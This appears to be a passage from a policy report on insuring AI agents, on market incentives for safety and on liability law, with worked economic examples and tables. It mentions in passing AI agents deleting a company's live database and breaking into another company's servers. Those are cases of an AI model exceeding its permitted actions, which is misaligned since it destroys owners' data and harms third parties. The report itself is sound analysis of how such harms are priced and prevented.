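Many companies that use AI can't buy some of this cover. AXA XL's 2024 AI extension is only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. Insurers can much more easily inspect a model that their client controls. The limits are also low compared with the largest losses. Even AIUC's $50 million is a tenth of what Delta claims to have lost in the CrowdStrike outage.

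### Does a better-tested agent pay less?

Companies that sell AI insurance claim that testing affects its price. Dawson and Wahl (2026), in *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market*, published by Armilla, argue that underwriting based on assurance can create enforceable financial incentives for AI safety. In Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, writers from AIUC make a similar claim about audits. Both companies profit if buyers believe these claims. Confirming them would require comparing the premiums of similar businesses whose agents fail at different rates.

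Outsiders would struggle to make that comparison. Researchers used state filings to learn how cyber insurers set prices, but RAND found no standalone AI policies in those filings. Some insurers cover a company only if it manages AI well. Beazley's underwriters, for example, ask structured questions about this. As with multi-factor authentication, such a condition rewards a company only for meeting the minimum.

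The discount might also be smaller than the cost of qualifying for it. If an agent has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $10 million loss, the expected claim is $100,000 a year. Halving the risk would justify a discount of about $50,000, which would not cover an audit and improvements costing $80,000 a year.

The audit could still be worthwhile if it helps the company sell its agent. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, attributes the boom in AI insurance start-ups to wary corporate customers who can't judge a young vendor's product. A certificate that wins one $500,000 contract would be worth far more to the vendor than the discount. Insurance would then reward reliability mainly by helping customers recognize it, much like the guarantees Akerlof described.

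### Why AI insurance is hard to price

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but they can identify few of those claims as AI losses. Businesses ranked AI as their second-biggest risk in a survey by the insurer Allianz, but it is not among the 20 largest causes of claims. Allianz thinks this is partly because insurers record AI losses under other headings (Hinton, 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*). If a chatbot leaks private data, for example, an insurer may record the loss as a privacy claim. Allianz is now building a system that records AI claims by cause.

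Public records don't fill the gap. RAND's study is the source of the figures of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits that appeared in the insurance press in October 2026. The two sets of data describe very different problems:

| RAND's data on generative AI | Total | Largest group | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public incidents | 713 | 599 (84%) involved misinformation or deepfakes | 114 |
| Lawsuits | 249 | 150 (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers trained models | 99 |

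The two largest groups give little evidence of how often a company's agent deletes data or misleads a customer. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports that deployers barely appear in the data. This doesn't show that their agents rarely fail, because deepfakes and copyright disputes are public almost by definition, while a company can usually repair a deleted database without telling anyone.

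The incident data also leave out the number of tasks that went well. The AI Risk Initiative at MIT recorded 179 AI incidents in 2023 and 453 in 2025. Incidents per use fell by about half if companies used AI five times as much in 2025 as in 2023, but rose by about a quarter if they used it only twice as much.

The size of a loss is equally hard to predict. Losses from a single coding agent could range from an hour's work to the value of a whole business. Allen gives a wider range, from the C$812 that false output cost Air Canada to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. He exaggerates the range by treating both as the same kind of failure, since the settlement concerned pirated books used in training.

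Models also change, so last year's claims may come from a product that no longer exists. Trout considers this a more serious problem than the lack of past claims, because an insurer can test an AI system much more cheaply than a nuclear plant. If an agent completes 30,000 independent trial tasks without a serious failure, the insurer can be 95% confident that the agent fails on fewer than one in 10,000 such tasks. At 50 cents per task, the trial costs $15,000, but the insurer should repeat it when the vendor changes the model. The trial also provides little evidence about situations the testers did not think of, and none about how much a failure would cost.

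The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers can't properly evaluate the most advanced models, partly because developers limit access to them and partly because models already score near the top of many public tests.

Finally, thousands of clients may rely on the same model, so one fault could lead to many claims at once. Cyber insurance carries the same accumulation risk. If 300 clients with $50 million policies all claimed the full amount, the claims would total $15 billion, about as much as the cyber insurance market was worth in 2025. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers this combined risk. They consider the combined risk the only truly new obstacle to insuring AI, and rate the risk of an individual system producing false output as insurable.

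RAND adds that many companies could have losses at the same time without any technical fault. If a court ruled that something they already do with AI is illegal, they could all be sued at once, and testing the model would not reveal that risk.

### Would insurers make AI safer?

Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's demands prevent more harm than the client's loss of caution causes. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls this a net regulatory effect. Trout is a research fellow at AIUC, which would profit from wider use of AI insurance, but finished the research before joining and received no money from the company for it.

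Trout argues mainly that the effect of insurance depends on how careful firms would be without it. Customers and courts already give firms some reason to prevent small accidents that hurt their own customers, so insurance has less to add there. It could help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders, which firms otherwise have only weak incentives to prevent.

Suppose a developer with $30 million in assets has a 1% yearly chance of causing $500 million of harm to strangers, and could halve that risk for $1 million a year. Without insurance, the precaution saves the developer only $150,000 a year on average, because the developer can't lose more than its $30 million. With full cover from an insurer that can check the precaution, the developer takes it because its premium falls from $5 million to $2.5 million. If the insurer can't check, the developer doesn't take the precaution, but it wouldn't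 have done so without insurance either. Even then, the $5 million premium gives the developer a reason to ask whether the activity is worth its risks.

However, this developer would not buy the policy voluntarily, because it would pay $5 million a year to avoid an expected loss of $300,000. The case for insurance is therefore strongest where firms have the least reason to buy it, so Trout favours making some cover compulsory.

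Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more sceptical. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they argue that insurers will struggle to tell safe AI companies from unsafe ones, as they did with computer security. Insurers also don't know which AI safeguards work best, and clients may leave an insurer that inspects them too closely. They make an exception for risks such as crashes by self-driving cars, which are visible and frequent enough to measure.

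They also warn that an insurer may find it cheaper to reduce a client's liability than to reduce the harm itself. After a computer break-in, lawyers supplied by the insurer have sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards were missing, because a victim could use that information in court. This saves the insurer money but makes the next break-in harder to prevent. Trout accepts that this happens and wants laws requiring companies to disclose incidents.

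Trout's historical examples are encouraging but not conclusive. In the 1910s, US states made employers liable for workplace injuries. Insurers then sent inspectors to factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Factory technology was also improving, so insurers were not responsible for the whole decline. In nuclear power, insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which proved much closer to the truth than an official estimate of one in 20,000. This shows that insurers can price a rare risk with little data, at least when the government also inspects every plant. It is weaker evidence that they could price the risk of software that runs in thousands of businesses.

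Allen instead argues that insurers already regulate AI by refusing to cover it, and that this will slow its adoption. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that such worries would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a separate market will develop. The growth of dedicated cover supports their view to some extent. But an insurance market can grow without making its clients safer, as Schwarcz and Wolff believe happened with cyber insurance.

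### Do exclusions discipline deployers or hurt victims?

An exclusion can make a company more careful because it restores the incentive that insurance had weakened. Whether it does depends largely on the company's assets. Suppose a company's agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 million of harm to a third party, and a court would hold the company liable for all of it. Extra monitoring would halve the risk for $20,000 a year, but the insurer would charge the same premium with or without it.

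| Deployer | With insurance | With AI excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Assets of $1 billion | No monitoring; victim receives $5 million | Monitoring; victim receives $5 million |
| Assets of $500,000 | No monitoring; victim receives $5 million | No monitoring; victim receives $500,000 |

Once the large deployer has to pay for the harm itself, monitoring saves it $25,000 a year, so it monitors, as the exclusion intended. The small deployer would save only $2,500, so it still does not monitor, and its victim loses nine tenths of the compensation. The exclusion therefore makes companies more careful only if they can pay for the harm they cause, and the victims of other companies are worse off.

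This assumes the deployer knows about the exclusion. Lucas reports that most brokers' clients haven't checked whether their policies cover AI. Fenwick warns that insurers sometimes narrow cover by revising definitions instead of adding an obvious AI exclusion, so a client may learn of the change only when it makes a claim. A company that wrongly believes it is covered has no extra reason to be careful, and its victims can still go unpaid.

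The exclusion may also put the cost on the wrong company. A deployer can restrict what an agent may do and check its work, but only the developer can repair the model. Developers' contracts cap their liability, so they bear little of the deployer's loss. Allen argues that small businesses and consumers bear the losses that large developers and deployers avoid. Developers also have trouble finding cover. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks in 2025, while it faced claims for billions.

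### Compulsory cover and a public backstop

Governments could require small companies to buy insurance if they can't pay damages and don't insure voluntarily. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a 2024 report from the Institute for Law & AI, recommends strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for certain uses. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, modelled on the rules for nuclear power.

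Trout wants a narrower requirement that covers only catastrophic risks and applies to a few major developers. It would bar them from relying on a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because a captive has little independence to challenge its owner. The developers could instead form a mutual, an insurer owned by its clients. Each member would have a reason to check the others, since it would help pay for their failures.

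If a mutual had five equal members, each would pay $2 billion of a $10 billion loss, so it would not spread the risk very far. Trout accepts that pooling works poorly for catastrophes and mainly values the incentive for members to monitor each other. But the members would be competitors and may not want to show each other how their systems work.

Allen proposes that the federal government pay for certified AI catastrophes above a certain amount, as it has for terrorism since 2002. He notes that nuclear insurance is a poor model for this, because there are about a hundred reactors, with known locations and a single regulator, while companies have built AI into millions of business processes. He argues that the guarantee would cost nothing if no catastrophe happened, but this leaves out its effect on behaviour. If the government pays everything above $20 billion, insurers have no financial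 reason to prevent a $20 billion loss from becoming a $100 billion one. Charging them for the guarantee would help only if the charge reflected how well their clients control the risk.

*We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) suggests a cheaper first step. The federal government already makes insurers estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks, and it could make them do the same for severe AI failures. The estimates would be rough, but an insurer that has to calculate what one faulty model could cost it is less likely to cover that risk unknowingly.

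Both sides of the debate want better data on AI failures. Allen proposes a voluntary, anonymous database, modelled on the US system for pilots to report near misses, with compulsory reports for severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Schwarcz and Wolff also want governments to require reports, because they doubt insurers will collect enough data themselves. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The law should improve the record of severe failures, but an insurer pricing an ordinary company's coding agent would also need data on small failures and the number of tasks the agent completed.

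## Economic models and proposals for relying on markets for AI safety

With so little data on how often AI agents fail, some researchers have worked out from theory how much safety a market would produce. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer of a language model and several competing deployers that build it into their businesses. They could be travel agencies whose chatbot sometimes gives customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. Events happen in this order:

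1. The developer decides how much safety training data to collect.
2. It bargains with each deployer separately over the fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer decides whether to collect more safety data for its own version.
4. The deployers decide how much to produce, and the market sets their prices.

A deployer's cost for each unit it sells, before the fee, is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b measures the extra cost of accidents when there is little safety data. The amount of the deployer's own data is k, and the amount of the developer's is n. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the developer's general data is less relevant to any one deployer's work than the deployer's own data. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the developer's examples are as useful as 100 of the deployer's. The exponent β sets how quickly the accident cost falls as data accumulates.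 If β is 1, doubling the useful data halves the accident cost.

A deployer collects data until one more example would cost as much as it saves. If it would stop at 300 examples and the developer's data are equivalent to 100, it collects the other 200 itself. Extra effort by the developer therefore replaces the deployer's effort, and raises total safety only once the developer's data exceed the deployer's target.

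### Why deployers spend more than suits them jointly

Suppose there are two deployers, the market size is 1, and their products have a substitutability of 0.5, on a scale where 0 means that they don't compete and 1 that they are identical. Tsoy's formula for a deployer's output then becomes

(1.5 − 2 · own unit cost + 0.5 · rival's unit cost) / 3.75

and its profit is the square of its output, before any flat fee and the cost of the safety data.

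| Unit costs | Profit of A | Profit of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.080 |
| A 0.4, B 0.5 | 0.064 | 0.035 | 0.099 |
| Both 0.4 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.115 |

If A alone makes its chatbot safer and cuts its cost to 0.4, A gains 0.024 and B loses 0.005, so about a fifth of A's gain comes from B. A has reason to pay for that part, but it adds nothing to the two firms' combined profits.

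Suppose the safety data cost each deployer 0.020. Each does better by collecting the data whatever its rival does, so both collect them, and each ends up with about 0.038, less than the 0.040 it started with. Customers gain because the price falls from 0.70 to 0.64. The deployers have overinvested only from their owners' point of view. When Tsoy also counts customers' gains from trade, two deployers never overinvest, and with a substitutability of 0.5, overinvestment requires at least eight deployers.

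More competition can reduce investment in safety. Additional competitors lower each deployer's sales and profits, so each has less to gain from cutting its costs. In the same model, with β at 1, a deployer with nine rivals aims for about a third less safety data than a deployer with one rival. This is still more than would maximize the industry's profit, because the profit-maximizing amount falls even further as competitors are added.

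### Why the developer may spend too little

The developer earns money from safety only through its fees. Suppose better training would be worth $100,000 to each of ten deployers, and the developer's bargaining power lets it capture half of any gain. The developer would collect $500,000, so it would turn down training that costs $700,000, even though the training is worth $1 million to the deployers. The deployers would be better off paying for it together, but each bargains alone.

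Tsoy finds that this shortfall, measured against the level that maximizes the industry's profit, always occurs when deployers still collect some data of their own. If the developer does all of the safety work, it can instead invest more than that level, because it can charge each deployer for an advantage over rivals that disappears once they all have it. With ten deployers and a substitutability of 0.5, a developer that captures more than a quarter of the gains through flat fees would overinvest in this way. Fees per use weaken the developer's incentive to invest because they raise the deployer's cost on every sale.

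These results depend on deployers bearing the costs of accidents, through lost reputation or penalties. Air Canada bore almost none of the cost of its chatbot's error until a passenger sued. If deployers bore only a tenth of accident costs, they would aim for about two thirds less safety data, assuming β is 1 and sales are unchanged. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophes and considers only smaller errors that decline smoothly as data accumulate. Everyone in the model knows how much accidents cost and how much data would prevent them, but Knight Capital and CrowdStrike did not.

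The model therefore gives some reason to rely on markets when errors are frequent and hurt the deployer's own business, but not when the failure is a rare attack on a stranger.

### When a weak rule makes things worse

A government might respond by setting a minimum level of safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that this can reduce safety if the rule is weak and applies only to the deployer. In the paper's simplest model, a developer adds some safety to a product, a deployer then adds more, and the two share revenue that rises with the final level of safety. Each one's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table assumes they split the revenue equally.

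| Rule | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Deployer must reach 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and deployer 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the developer and the deployer each add 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.50. If a rule requires the deployer to bring safety up to 0.49, the developer can stop working on it, because the deployer will do all the work and still share the revenue. The deployer makes almost nothing but has no better option. The developer can also stop if the floor is 0.40, which leaves the product a fifth less safe than it would be with no rule.

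Rules that bind both firms can raise both firms' profits. Each firm's effort also raises the other's revenue, so without a rule each does too little, and neither can trust the other's promise to do more. A rule makes that promise enforceable. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs and bargaining. The timing of the bargaining probably matters too. In their model, the firms agree on how to share revenue before the developer does its safety work, so the developer gets its share even if it does none. In Tsoy's, the developer does the work before bargaining, so a safer AI model earns it a higher fee. Many small deployers don't bargain at all and pay a published price. Neither paper shows how a rule would affect them, but the risk of backfiring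 is a reason not to regulate deployers alone.

### Does competition reward safety or haste?

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield are less optimistic about competition in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argue that developers may invest too little in safety because testing takes time and reaching the market first can be valuable. Suppose two developers can either test a new agent fully or rush it out, with these profits:

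| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | $100 million | $60 million |
| Developer rushes | $130 million | $80 million |

Rushing is more profitable whatever the rival does, so both firms rush and each earns $80 million instead of $100 million. In Tsoy's model the safer firm takes business from its rivals, whereas here it loses business to them. Which of these happens depends on whether customers notice the benefit of the safety work or only the delay. As with coding agents, they are much more likely to notice a drop in everyday mistakes than the absence of a rare disaster.

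The three look for conditions that make cooperation more likely, including trust between developers and a smaller reward for rushing while a rival tests. If that reward were $90 million instead of $130 million, a developer that expected its rival to test would test too. It would still rush if it expected the rival to rush, so the smaller reward helps only if the developers also trust each other or can check whether the other is testing. Competitors that agree on when to release their products also risk breaking antitrust law.

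### Can market forces replace lawsuits?

Lawyers and economists debated a similar question about ordinary products long before AI agents existed. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, question whether manufacturers of widely sold products should have to compensate customers injured by those products. They argue that manufacturers already lose sales when their products prove dangerous. After seven people died from contaminated Tylenol capsules in 1982, the painkiller's market share fell from 35% to 5%. Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90% after an E. coli outbreak. Safety can also attract buyers, as Volvo's higher prices show.

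Audi's US sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated by themselves, although a government study later attributed the acceleration to driver error. Customers therefore punish firms for perceived risks, which may differ from the actual risks.

Lawsuits are also expensive. For every dollar that injured customers receive, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal costs. Liability therefore has to prevent many accidents to be worthwhile, and Polinsky and Shavell found little evidence that it does. For example, makers of small aircraft spent about nine times as much on liability and legal defence in the 1980s as in the 1970s, but researchers could not link any fall in fatal accidents to the increase.

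Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that this sets an easier test for markets than for the law, because it accepts a few stories about falling sales as proof that markets work but requires statistical evidence for liability that the available data could hardly provide. They cite interviews from 1983 in which executives of large firms said that liability influenced product design more than regulation or reputation did, though it often didn't make clear what they should change. A study of car safety likewise judged that liability had usually contributed to improvements.

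They also object that markets react late. Defective Firestone tyres probably killed several hundred people over several years before the recall. The three kinds of pressure also depend on each other, because a lawsuit can uncover the facts that journalists report and regulators act on. If lawsuits disappeared, market pressure might weaken too. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge this effect but give it less weight.

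Business software is close to a test of how markets work without liability, because contracts already cap most of what a vendor owes. CrowdStrike and Replit repaired their products within days without a court order, as Polinsky and Shavell would expect. But both had left out basic precautions until a customer was harmed, which supports Goldberg and Zipursky's point about delay. And unlike most Tylenol buyers, CrowdStrike's customers stayed, partly because of switching costs.

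Polinsky and Shavell limit their argument to harm suffered by customers. A pizza parlour loses customers if its pizza makes them ill, but not if its delivery drivers hit pedestrians. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion in the quarter after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the case for liability is stronger when the victims are not customers. By their reasoning, OpenAI's popularity with its customers was no substitute for liability to Hugging Face.

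### Diffuse, delayed and untraceable harm

Markets can fail to penalize firms even for harm to their own customers. Polinsky and Shavell expect a weak market response when losses are small or rare, appear years later, or are hard to trace to a product. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by an international group of experts under Yoshua Bengio, similarly argues that AI developers have too little reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

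Suppose an AI system does $100 million of harm. If it costs ten million people $10 each, hardly any of them will find it worth suing or even complaining. If the harm appears only after 20 years, a company that discounts the future at 5% a year treats it as a cost of $38 million today. If victims can trace the harm to the company in only one case out of ten, the expected cost falls to $3.8 million. The managers who made the decision may also have left during those 20 years.

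A deleted database has none of these features, since the victim usually knows within hours what happened and which agent did it. The argument applies much better to disinformation or a gradual loss of skills. It also applies to small intrusions by agents that nobody identifies.

### Disclosure, audits and procurement

Several proposals try to make more of these costs return to the firm. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, recommend auditing, procurement standards and investors' due diligence, as well as insurance, all supported by standard disclosures. They argue that uncertainty about risk already discourages companies from adopting AI, so that reducing it would also help developers to sell. They value an investment in AI as

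expected return − λ · standard deviation of the return

where λ measures how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a company expects an agent to earn it $10 million, with a standard deviation of $4 million, and its λ is 1. The agent is worth $6 million to the company. If better information reduced the standard deviation to $2 million, the agent would be worth $8 million, so the company would pay up to $2 million for that information.

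The formula shows why buyers might want audits and disclosure, and why that demand is limited. Harm to strangers doesn't reduce the expected return unless someone makes the company pay for it. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that market forces alone can protect society.

Disclosure would give customers and investors the information they need to tell a reliable agent from an unreliable one, but companies can disclose a great deal without making comparison possible. For example, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Buyers still can't look up how often a developer's agents fail, because the law defines those incidents too narrowly to include an ordinary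 database deletion and the state publishes only anonymised summaries.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 26 minutes. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Both laws give authorities information they could act on, which may matter more than any response by customers.

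**Audits** would check the seller's own statements. An auditor can also examine a system whose details the developer wants to keep secret, so Tomei and colleagues see audits as a compromise between secrecy and full disclosure. Their usefulness depends on their quality. Suppose 20% of agents are unsafe, and a strict audit rejects 70% of those along with 5% of the safe ones. Only about 7% of the agents that pass are unsafe. If a lenient audit rejects 20% of the unsafe agents, about 17% of those that pass are unsafe, so a buyer learns almost nothing from the certificate. Developers usually choose and pay their auditors, and they have good reason to prefer the lenient one unless buyers can tell the two apart.

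**Procurement standards** would give customers bargaining power. Suppose a thorough test of an agent costs $1 million and would save each of 100 customers $30,000. No single customer would pay for the test, but together they would save $3 million. If they all refuse to buy untested agents, the vendor has to run the test. A government buyer can also require protections for third parties, which private buyers have little reason to pay for.

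The standard works only if buyers keep to it even when an agent that fails to meet it is cheaper or more capable. Replit's switch to a cheaper model suggests how strong the temptation to abandon the standard can be. A vendor can also ignore the standard if the buyers who back it account for only a small part of the vendor's sales.

### Liability in Europe and the United States

Liability can make a firm pay for harm to people who never bought anything from it, which the other three mostly cannot do. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further in this direction than the old rules did. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies place on the market after that date.

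The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer must compensate people harmed by a defect even if it wasn't negligent, and it can't exclude this liability by contract. Courts can order it to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if it refuses. The table applies these rules to harms like those in earlier cases, as if they had happened in the EU after the deadline.

| Harm | Could the victim claim under the directive? |
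|---|---|
| A defective robotaxi injures a pedestrian | Yes |
| A defective agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes |
| A chatbot's wrong advice costs a passenger money | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A coding agent deletes a company's live database | No, because the data are for business use |
| AI agents break into another company's servers | No, because only individuals can claim |

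The directive therefore helps strangers who suffer physical harm but leaves out most losses that business agents have caused so far. Victims may still have claims under national contract or negligence law. The European Commission proposed another directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, so most claims depend on state law. US courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims over a chatbot go ahead. However, product liability in most states doesn't cover purely financial losses. California's AB 316, which LASST relies on against OpenAI, removes only one possible defence. Victims can't sue over violations of the California and New York transparency laws, and the penalties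 go to the state.

Whether the law holds the developer or the deployer liable may matter less than one would expect. Tsoy finds that moving an existing liability from deployers to the developer changes only the fees, because the developer charges more to cover it. New liability increases safety investment if safety work can reduce most of the added costs. Otherwise, it mainly makes the business less profitable, which leaves less reason to invest. But this assumes that the two sides can bargain freely over both the fee and the safety work, and that each can pay what it owes. If the deployer can't pay damages but the developer can, making the developer liable would matter a lot.

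Liability has weaknesses even when a company can pay. Victims have to discover the harm, trace it to its cause and afford a lawsuit, so liability does little about the diffuse and delayed harms in the Safety Report. It can also discourage products that would reduce harm overall. Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* warns that courts find new products harder to judge than familiar ones, and may be biased against new kinds of risk. Suppose a robotaxi fleet prevents ten injuries that human drivers would have caused, but causes two of a new kind. The company may have to pay for the two injuries it caused, but it earns nothing for the ten it prevented unless riders accept a higher fare. Courts could reduce this problem by comparing the fleet with human drivers when deciding whether its software was defective.
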